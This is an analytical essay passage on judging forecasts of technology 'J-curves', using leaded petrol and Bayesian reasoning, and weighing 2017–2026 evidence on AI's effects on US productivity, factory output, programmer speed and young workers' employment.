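Other omitted technologies worked well and did harm until governments stopped them. General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. A government committee decided in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. Leaded petrol then spread around the world, and the exhaust damaged children's brains for decades.

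Exposure to lead began to fall in the 1970s because governments restricted it, not because experience with the product made it less harmful. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average American's blood lead level dropped by more than three-quarters. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. A graph of children's health might show a decline followed by a recovery, but the recovery would have come from getting rid of the technology, so it wouldn't be evidence that a technology's harms fade as it matures.

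To build a fair reference class, a forecaster should choose cases before looking at how they ended, using features that people could see during the dip. Such classes are often small. If four of ten similar technologies recovered, the best estimate of the recovery rate is about 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%.

### Motivated pessimism

People can also have motives for predicting that a recovery will never come. Such a forecast may help a campaigner raise more money, a journalist find more readers, or an established company put customers off a rival's product. Krizan and Windschitl discuss how wanting a good outcome can make people less optimistic about it, since those who dread disappointment may prepare for the worst. Pessimists can also select their evidence by citing only hand-loom weavers, asbestos and leaded petrol, just as optimists can by citing only steam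 and electricity.

Pessimists use the timing excuse too. In 2009, long after Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast had failed, he and his wife Anne wrote that the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* may have been that it was too optimistic about the future.

Ehrlich once made a forecast that could clearly fail. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him and two colleagues that a basket of five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after inflation. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The result is weaker evidence about scarcity than Simon's admirers think, because economists later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900. But both men had agreed in advance on what to measure, when to measure it and which result would win, and few people who predict a recovery, or rule one out, do this.

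### Six questions to ask

1. Did anyone predict the dip beforehand, with a date and a size?
2. Can people see the proposed mechanism at work in separate data?
3. Have early adopters already turned the corner?
4. Does the force that is supposed to cause the turn exist, and is it growing?
5. Will the people who were harmed share in the recovery?
6. What result would end the claim?

A manager who predicts before a reorganisation that output will fall by 5 to 10% for six months risks being proved wrong. Explaining a 30% fall afterwards carries no such risk, because people can find an explanation for a fall of any size. Even a correct prediction of the dip may be only weak evidence that output will recover, since a reorganisation that is going to fail will often lower output too.

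Checking the proposed mechanism against separate data helps avoid circular reasoning. If recorded output is low because staff are busy building new systems, payrolls and training budgets should show the hours and money spent on that work. Someone who infers hidden investment from poor productivity figures, and then uses it to explain the same figures, has no independent evidence that the investment took place.

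Early adopters have had more time to get through the dip. If recovery takes about five years, firms that started six years ago should be doing better than they did before they started, and better than similar firms that waited. The comparison with similar firms matters because early adopters are often better managed and might have prospered anyway.

The force expected to bring about a recovery can be real but too weak. Suppose a technology displaces 100,000 workers a year, and a retraining scheme starts with 5,000 places and doubles each year. The scheme doesn't have more places than newly displaced workers until year six, and by the end of year five 345,000 people are waiting for a place. A forecaster who says only that retraining is growing fast leaves out this backlog, which is what matters most to the people in it.

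A forecast of recovery should comfort the people harmed only if they will share in the recovery. The average can recover whether or not they do, so averages can't tell us whether they will, as the telephone operators' case showed.

A forecaster should say in advance what result would prove the forecast wrong. "Productivity will eventually rise" is consistent with any result, but "Firms that adopted at least six years ago will be more productive than similar firms by 2030" could turn out to be false in 2030. The second forecast also makes clear what data to collect in the meantime.

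### How much an observation should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. With R for recovery, F for failure and E for the evidence,

P(R given E) = P(R) × P(E given R) / [P(R) × P(E given R) + P(F) × P(E given F)]

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance of recovery, and that the probabilities of various observations are as follows.

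| Observation | Probability if recovery is coming | Probability if it is not | New estimate of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dip | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Early adopters gain | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Early adopters do not gain | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |

The dip is equally likely whether or not a recovery follows, so it isn't evidence for either outcome. People are therefore mistaken when they cite the losses as a sign that the J-curve is on schedule or as proof of failure.

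Gains by early adopters are three times as likely if a recovery is coming, so the estimate rises to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

If early adopters do not gain, it falls to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20 / 0.60 = 33%

A forecaster who starts from the 40% chance implied by The Economist's count, instead of 50%, ends up at 67% or 25%.

The estimate depends heavily on the probabilities used. If well-managed early adopters would probably do well even with a technology that never helps anyone else, the 0.2 might need to be 0.5, and their gains would raise the estimate only from 50% to 55%. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Treating two reports on the same early adopters as independent would raise the estimate to 90%, when the evidence supports only 75%.

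Wishful thinking can distort a forecast after the result is known. A believer who sees no gains might decide that it was too early to expect any, and raise the probability that a coming recovery would show no gains yet from 0.4 to 0.8. The estimated chance of recovery then stays at 50% despite the disappointing result. Writing the probabilities down beforehand, as Tetlock had some of his experts do, at least makes the change visible.

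The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how much confidence in a forecast should fall as time passes without a recovery. If the chance of recovery is 50%, and a recovery is equally likely to start in any of the next ten years if it comes, the estimate should fall to 33% after five years without one and 17% after eight. After ten years it should be zero. If the forecaster then says that the period was always meant to be twenty years, the estimate rises back to 33%, even though there is no new evidence of a recovery.

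### The questions applied to past cases

The table uses only facts that a well-informed person could have found at the date shown.

| Case and date | What people could have known | Reasonable forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers, 1820 | Pay had halved, the trade was still crowded, and the mills preferred women and children | No recovery for most weavers | Their pay never recovered |
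| Average British wages, 1830 | Farm wages had done much better in Lancashire than in Dorset, but there was no national series | Very uncertain | Growth resumed in the 1830s |
| Electric motors, 1901 | Some electrified factories were producing far more | Wider gains likely, date unknown | Productivity surged after the First World War |
| Computers, 1993 | Large firms that used more computers were producing more | Wider gains likely | National productivity growth rose from 1995 |
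| Small Indian farms, 1974 | The new seed worked on small plots, but only with enough water | Recovery likely only with irrigation | Small irrigated farms caught up in some places |
| Older telephone operators, around 1930 | Many who found other work were earning less | Lasting losses for many | They were more often out of work ten years later |

Francis Crocker, an electrical engineer who had co-founded a company that made electric motors, reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20 or 30% more after switching to electric drive, with the same machinery, floor space and workers. Because Crocker was an interested party, a sceptic could have halved his figure and still concluded that some early adopters were well ahead. But the sceptic could not have learned from it that national gains were almost two decades away.

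In 1993, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt reported high returns to computer spending at several hundred large American firms in 1987–1991, when national productivity figures were still poor. This was much better evidence for a recovery than an analogy with the dynamo, because it came from data on computers themselves. It was not proof, since well-run firms may simply have bought more computers.

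The questions would have helped least with British wages, because nobody had predicted the slow growth or said when it would end. Someone working through the list in 1830 would have hardly changed their view, even though wages were about to rise.

The table may make the six questions look better than they are, because the relevant facts are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. A fair test would have people apply the questions to old forecasts without knowing the outcomes, then compare the results with simple guesses based on how similar cases turned out.

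### Where the questions fail

Looking for a force that would end a technology's harm is a poor way to predict political decisions. Someone who tried this in 1965 with leaded petrol would have found few restrictions and a powerful industry. Within about ten years, American regulators were cutting the lead in petrol. Laws can arrive quickly after decades of inaction, so a weak force today doesn't rule out a sudden change. A forecaster who expects a law to bring the recovery should therefore estimate how likely that law is to pass.

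Forecasts can also change what they predict, as the warnings of the Green Revolution's critics may have done. An optimistic forecast can prevent a recovery if officials conclude from it that they don't need to act. In either case, the outcome doesn't reliably show how well the forecaster reasoned.

Sometimes there are no early adopters to watch, because a technology reaches everybody at about the same time. The first serious failure may also do damage that nobody can undo. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a factory tries a new layout, because the owner can go back to the old one, but it is a bad policy when the evidence would be an irreversible disaster.

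Recovery forecasts are hardest to judge when a case has no close precedent. One forecaster may compare a new technology to electricity and start with an 80% chance of recovery, while another compares it to leaded petrol and starts with 20%, and neither can show that the other has chosen the wrong comparison. If early adopters then gain, the first may think this three times as likely under recovery as under failure, and the second only 1.25 times as likely. The first now puts the chance of recovery at 92% and the second at 24%, though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Averaging their answers would hide how little anyone knows.

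## AI and productivity, 2017 to 2026

Economists were comparing AI with electricity several years before ChatGPT. In 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that AI would raise productivity only after firms had spent years learning to use it. They were writing about AI that recognised images and speech and steered cars. In one of their examples, self-driving vehicles reduce the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years. The private sector then needs 120 million workers instead of 122 million for the same output, so productivity rises by 1.7%, or about 0.17% a year, which would barely show up in the national figures.

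Brynjolfsson later suggested that AI was in the early part of a J-curve. In February 2026 he wrote that the United States was leaving the investment phase for a "harvest phase". Ma reports that he estimated productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more than the earlier figures implied.

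The revision made little difference. The United States has about 159 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 of them raises output per worker by about 0.25%. Most of the 2.7% came from strong output growth, which can have many causes. Brynjolfsson himself wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data.

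### The national figures since 2023

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

The first three rows cover the business sector and come from the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026). The last two rows exclude farms. The quarterly figure, which the government published on 5 November, comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and the rise over the whole year comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

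The 3.6% is an annualized rate, which means that productivity rose by about 0.9% in three months and would grow by 3.6% if it kept up that pace for a year. Growth over the whole year was 2.1%, so it must have averaged only about 1.6% a year in the other three quarters, close to the rate before 2023. Fortune (2026) noted in May that growth had slowed in the first quarter of 2026. The first figures after Brynjolfsson's announcement are therefore better than the old average but lower than his estimate for 2025.

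Capital investment and heavier use of workers and equipment explain much of the improvement since 2023. According to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), the San Francisco Fed attributes 1.3 points of the 2.5% annual growth to them. That is nearly double what they contributed between 2005 and 2022, so they account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration. That leaves about 0.4 points a year for everything else, including any benefit from using AI. But some of the investment went into data centres, so AI may have raised labour productivity by prompting companies to buy more computers.

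Economists at the Federal Reserve Board are more sceptical than Brynjolfsson about how much AI has raised national productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the effect is still small and that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. The timing supports them, because growth was already faster in 2023, when few firms had done much with ChatGPT. They published in November but finished most of the analysis in June, so they could not take the strong third quarter into account. They also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson mainly about when those effects arrive.

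His own model, the productivity J-curve, raises a further difficulty. In it, official figures overstate growth once firms have built up their hidden assets and slowed their investment in new ones. But AI investment was still booming in mid-2026. If firms are adding hidden assets as fast as they are adding data centres, the official figures still understate growth, and the United States is still in the investment phase. Real productivity gains could arrive during that phase, but they wouldn't be the surge in measured growth that the model predicts for later.

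If AI is already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing grew by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector produces roughly 5% of American output, so the extra six percentage points of growth would add about 0.3 points to national growth. But the sector includes data centres, which employ few people. A company that doubles its servers and rents them all out can double its output per worker even if its staff never use AI.

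A broader comparison in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) is less encouraging. It sorts industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady over time. The most exposed group was already ahead before AI arrived, so its lead is not evidence that AI helped.

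### American factories

The best evidence of an actual dip concerns an older kind of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper that Brynjolfsson co-wrote, uses two government surveys. One covers AI use at about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017, and the other covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. Managers reported whether they used AI for work such as quality control and maintenance, or in forms such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. About 23% of plants used some AI in 2021, most of them not very intensively.

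The paper combines the answers into an index of AI use. Plants that use more AI produce more, but this advantage disappears after controlling for size and industry. With a full set of controls, TFP is 1.33% lower at plants whose AI use is one standard deviation higher. This estimate is only just statistically significant, and it depends on the last control, for buildings and equipment. Without that control, the difference is 0.3% and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

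Such comparisons may still flatter AI, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt it. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked for something that affects a plant's use of AI but does not affect its output in any other way, which economists call an instrumental variable. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers had not done so used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6% less with the same number of workers. If AI caused the whole gap, its effect on the logarithm of output is

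−0.0639 / 0.0827 = −0.77 per standard deviation of AI use

which means that output per worker is 54% lower. The same method gives a 44% fall in TFP, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 65%.

The 44% estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the plants that used a lot of AI only because they happened to have the expertise. They make up about 3% of the sample. They were less likely than other plants to have their information in digital form, so they probably had less data for training an AI system. The estimate does not cover companies that were well prepared for AI, because they would have adopted it anyway.

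Even for marginal adopters, 44% may be far too high. The calculation divides the output gap by 0.083, which multiplies any error in the gap by twelve. The managers who look into AI and discover that they lack the expertise may be ambitious ones at good plants, while managers with no interest in AI never notice that they lack it. Part of the 6% gap would then have nothing to do with AI. If half of it arose this way, output per worker would fall by 32% instead of 54%.

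McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant, where expertise made no measurable difference to AI use. If AI is the only cause of the gap, the gap should vanish in these groups. They found gaps of 1 to 2%, but the margins of error include 6%, so the check is weak. A third method, which followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, gave a productivity loss of about 2% per standard deviation of AI use. All three methods indicate that AI lowered productivity at first, but their estimates of the size of the loss differ.

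The plants also changed in ways that suggest real disruption, not only unrecorded investment. Plants that adopted more AI accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff, according to the instrumental-variable estimates. The losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old, which dropped practices such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that abandoning these practices explains about half of the older plants' losses. A factory that installs AI might avoid some of the dip by keeping these practices. Other plants in the same company often gained, so the company could gain overall even if the plant that adopted AI did not.

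### How much did the factories recover?

Firms that used more AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than other survivors. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8% over the four years, revenue by 0.5% and output per worker by 0.3%. But this growth began from a lower starting point. AI use was associated with a 2.6% loss of sales between 2012 and 2017, and the extra revenue made up less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different controls, but the survivors may still have been far from breaking even. The surveys do not record when each firm adopted AI, and nobody has observed the point at which losses turn into gains.

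Looking only at survivors can also make a recovery look better than it was. Suppose 100 firms each sell $100 million of goods a year, and problems with AI cut this to $90 million. Four years later, 80 of them sell $99 million each and the other 20 have closed. The survivors' sales have grown by 10%, but the original group's total sales have fallen from $9 billion to $7.9 billion. McElheran and colleagues do not show that AI users closed more often than other firms, but they accept that their estimates of later growth are probably too favourable. Their four-year study period also includes the pandemic, which may have helped firms that had already automated.

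The AI in these factories was not generative. A machine-vision system has to fit a particular production line, and a mistake can stop the line, whereas an office worker can try a chatbot on an existing computer and ignore a bad answer. The factory results are therefore better evidence that reorganising work is disruptive than of how deep or long a productivity dip from generative AI would be.

More recent research by Tania Babina and colleagues, as summarised by ITIF, found gains without an initial loss among American firms from 2018 to 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had TFP growth 7.5 percentage points higher over the six years. But the research measured the hiring of AI workers rather than the use of AI in plants, and firms that are doing well can afford to hire more of these specialists.

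### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers took up generative AI early, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has run two experiments on how it affects their speed (METR 2026). In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers chose tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A developer who takes 19% longer per task finishes about 16% fewer tasks in the same time.

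The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their estimate for work they had just done was off by about 40 percentage points. They were a small group of experts working on code they knew well, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers. The misjudgement matters more widely, because much of the evidence that AI raises productivity comes from asking people. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American executives also perceive larger gains than their firms' figures show.

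METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new developers 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR does not trust either estimate. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

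Holding back tasks that AI does well biases the measured time saving downwards. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI does well, the measured saving is 10 hours out of 70, or 14%. METR thinks that the true gains in early 2026 were probably larger than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

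A change from 19% slower to 18% faster would look like a J-curve, but the tools also improved between METR's two experiments. If the developers got faster only because the tools improved, the early slowdown did not contribute to the later gain, and a firm that waited a year would have had the same gain without the loss. An experiment could separate the effect of practice from the effect of better tools by giving practised users the old tools again, but METR did not do this.

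In early 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. People use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset, and count all the hours the task would have taken by hand as time saved. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

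### One formula, two forecasts

Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and forecast 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
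| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs on each such task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |

The forecast is the product of the four inputs:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66%

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8%

Acemoglu's first two inputs mean that firms use AI for 4.6% of tasks. AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 27%, and labour is about half of their total cost, so the tasks become about 14% cheaper. A 14% saving on 4.6% of the economy is a 0.66% saving overall.

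Acemoglu's forecast rises to 2.0% with Aghion and Bunel's figure for the tasks AI can affect. Also using their figure for the share of those tasks worth automating raises it to 4.3%. Adding their cost saving brings it to 6.4%, and adding their labour share brings it to 6.8%. Most of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about how widely firms will use AI, and less from assumptions about how much it helps once they use it.

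Acemoglu's estimate of how widely firms will use AI now looks too low. His 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to build a system for one narrow purpose, but he applied it to AI in general. He also chose his inputs before firms had much experience with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Prices have fallen too. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If a worker does a task for $20 and AI costs $30, the firm keeps the worker, but if the price of AI falls threefold, to $10, the firm switches to AI. But the cost of connecting AI to a company's own systems does not fall as fast, and it can exceed the cost of running the model.

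Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving could also be too high. It comes from early experiments on tasks such as writing and customer support, where it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer is good. He expected AI to help less with harder tasks, and cut his forecast to about 0.53% to allow for this. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes his view that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Both forecasts, however, count only cost savings on existing tasks. The gains could be much larger if AI speeds up scientific research or leads to new products.

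The formula also leaves out the cost of adjustment, so it predicts no dip. Suppose firms spend 0.3% of output a year on reorganising, and the gains build up evenly over ten years. With Acemoglu's gain, the economy is worse off in each of the first four years and recovers its accumulated losses only in year nine. With Aghion and Bunel's gain, it is ahead from the first year. The same cost of reorganisation can therefore produce a long J-curve or none, depending on the size of the gain.

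Other forecasts are higher still. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which sells AI, uses a similar method for three scenarios, in which TFP rises by 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over the six years to 2030. The extreme scenario assumes that AI can affect half of all tasks, that firms use it for 60% of those, and that it cuts the cost of each by more than half. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes 2023 forecasts of an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, by Goldman Sachs, and 2.8 points, by a group that included Brynjolfsson. Most economists expect less. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected much better AI by 2030 but TFP close to its historical trend.

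### When should the gains appear?

Goldman Sachs's study of computers found significant gains only after eight years and a peak in year twelve. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI's gains would arrive in about 2030 and peak near 2034, too late to explain the strong productivity growth of 2025. But if it starts in 2017, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues made their argument and some of the factories McElheran studied already used AI, the gains were due in 2025, the year in which Brynjolfsson thinks productivity jumped. A forecaster can therefore make the timetable fit almost any year by choosing the starting date.

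AI could well raise productivity sooner than computers did. Firms already have computers and fast internet connections, which took years to spread. They can rent AI by the task instead of buying equipment, and AI agents can write some of the software that connects AI to older systems. Soto and colleagues note that METR's tests suggest the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months.

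The need to reorganise delayed the gains from computers most, and AI removes only part of that obstacle. An AI agent can rewrite a bank's loan software in a weekend, but the bank still has to decide who is responsible when the agent approves a bad loan. Memory chip prices have also risen as data centres compete for the chips. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Gains before 2030 therefore seem likely in some industries, but Goldman's dates remain reasonable for the economy as a whole.

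National figures may take much longer than that to show who was right. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 points for reasons unrelated to AI. After n years, the average has a standard error of 1.2/√n. To be reasonably sure of a difference of d points, an economist needs d to be at least twice the standard error, so

n = (2.4 / d)²

| Forecasts to tell apart | Difference in annual TFP growth | Years needed |
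|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | 0.61 points | About 15 |
| Korinek's modest and substantial scenarios | 0.39 points | About 38 |
| Korinek's modest and extreme scenarios | 1.98 points | About 1.5 |

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves, spreads and raises productivity. By this arithmetic, national productivity figures could show this that soon only if something like the extreme scenario happens and its gains arrive evenly instead of bunching near 2030. Comparisons between industries or firms should show it sooner, because a recession or a surge in spending affects both groups being compared.

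### The six questions in December 2026

| Question | AI in factories, 2017–2021 | Generative AI in the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone predict the dip, with a date and a size? | The direction only | No, and national growth rose |
| Is the mechanism visible in separate data? | Yes, in inventories, robots and management practices | Spending is visible, but reorganisation mostly isn't |
| Have early adopters turned the corner? | Survivors grew faster, but nobody has shown that they made up their losses | Some probably have |
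| Does the force behind the turn exist, and is it growing? | Unknown after 2021 | Yes, though most use is still shallow |
| Will those who were harmed share in the recovery? | Not the firms that closed | Productivity figures cannot show this |
| What result would end the claim? | None stated | None stated with a date |

*Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) dates the slowdown in American productivity growth to the middle or late 2000s, well before firms used much AI. Growth has been faster since generative AI arrived, so the national data show no dip caused by AI. People who describe 2025 as the upturn of AI's J-curve, in which productivity growth falls before it rises, are counting the older slowdown as the fall. The evidence fits a delayed gain better than a J-curve.

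The case for a gain is much stronger than the case for a dip. Models are getting better and cheaper, and more firms use them. Brynjolfsson has found a small group of heavy users whose agents finish work in hours that used to take weeks. If other firms can copy them, national productivity should rise. But he hasn't shown that there were enough such firms in 2025 to raise the national average, and investment could explain much of the growth instead.

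Soto and colleagues suggest a better test, which is whether productivity in the industries most exposed to AI pulls further ahead of the rest. A forecaster could make this falsifiable by predicting that the gap in productivity growth between information, finance and professional services on one side and construction, hotels and transport on the other will be wider from 2025 to 2030 than it was in the decade before ChatGPT. A matching test for firms would compare those that adopted AI by 2024 with similar firms that waited, including any that had gone out of business by 2030.

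## AI, jobs and wages: temporary loss, lasting loss or a later fall

Even if AI raises productivity, workers may not share in the gain. Some forecasters expect people to lose work for a while and then move into new jobs. Others think workers will recover only if governments and AI developers make the right choices. Many economists expect little harm to workers as a whole. A few expect wages to rise at first and then fall once AI can do nearly all human work, the reverse of a J-curve.

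### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence so far comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take on.

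Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The ratio is

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

so young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show nothing comparable. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly reacted.

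The 19% measures a gap between young people's employment in exposed occupations and in other occupations, not the share who lost work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten of the first group take the other kind of job instead. The ratio is then 90/110, a gap of 18%, although everyone is still employed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did fall by about 2% while employment at all ages rose by about 6%, but part of the 19% probably reflects a change in which jobs young people took.

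Several facts suggest that AI contributed. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is also largest where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, judging by Anthropic's records of the use of its model Claude. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising.

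Other facts weaken the case that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. It also shrinks when the comparison allows for education, but this is hard to interpret, since AI may be affecting graduates' jobs precisely because those jobs rely on knowledge from books and courses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method after they improved their data. They describe the pattern as an early sign and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

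The data also follow age groups rather than individuals. Someone who was 22 in November 2022 has since left the youngest group, so the series cannot show whether graduates who missed out on a first job in 2023 have caught up.

### Missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also finds that the problem is hiring, not layoffs. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing at their 2005 to 2019 rate. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average.

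The gap of 1.5 million jobs depends on the trend used as the baseline. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons other than AI, the trend would now be about 1.15 million jobs lower and the gap three-quarters smaller. The report mentions two such reasons, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

White-collar employment has fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But few firms could have replaced staff with ChatGPT by then, only five months after its release, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI later prolonged it.

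### Studies that find no clear effect

The strongest challenge to the ADP findings comes from Denmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers there, but no strong link with whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect adopters to cut back more. But the comparison could miss some effects, because a firm that has not adopted AI may still stop hiring juniors if it expects to use AI next year, or if its customers now use AI to do the work themselves.

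In the United States, Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a 2026 summit at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that unemployment was rising much more slowly in the most exposed occupations than elsewhere. This finding and the ADP series, which it seems to contradict, can both be true because government statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never found a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer.

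Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Torsten Slok of Apollo counts five competing measures that give different results, according to Fortune (2026). The ADP pattern appears under several of them, but they all give one score to a whole occupation. Such scores miss differences between similar jobs, which Furman (2026) illustrates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, and thinks that AI could do most of what its junior staff did, because they analysed data and wrote memos. He considers junior staff at the National Economic Council safer because, although it hires similar people, they spend much more time running meetings and building coalitions.

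Together, the studies make it likely that employers are hiring fewer young people for work exposed to AI and that AI is one reason. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the decline AI caused.

### Why many economists expect little aggregate harm

The optimists' best argument comes from total employment. In the ADP sample, employment grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026 even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. AI usually takes over only parts of a job, and if it makes a lawyer's or designer's work cheaper, customers may buy more of it. Firms also take years to change how they work, which gives people time to retire, retrain or choose a different career. Carollo and colleagues call the effects on the labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed", though they think most of the transition is still to come.

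Most forecasts by economists are close to this view. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, the median economist expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

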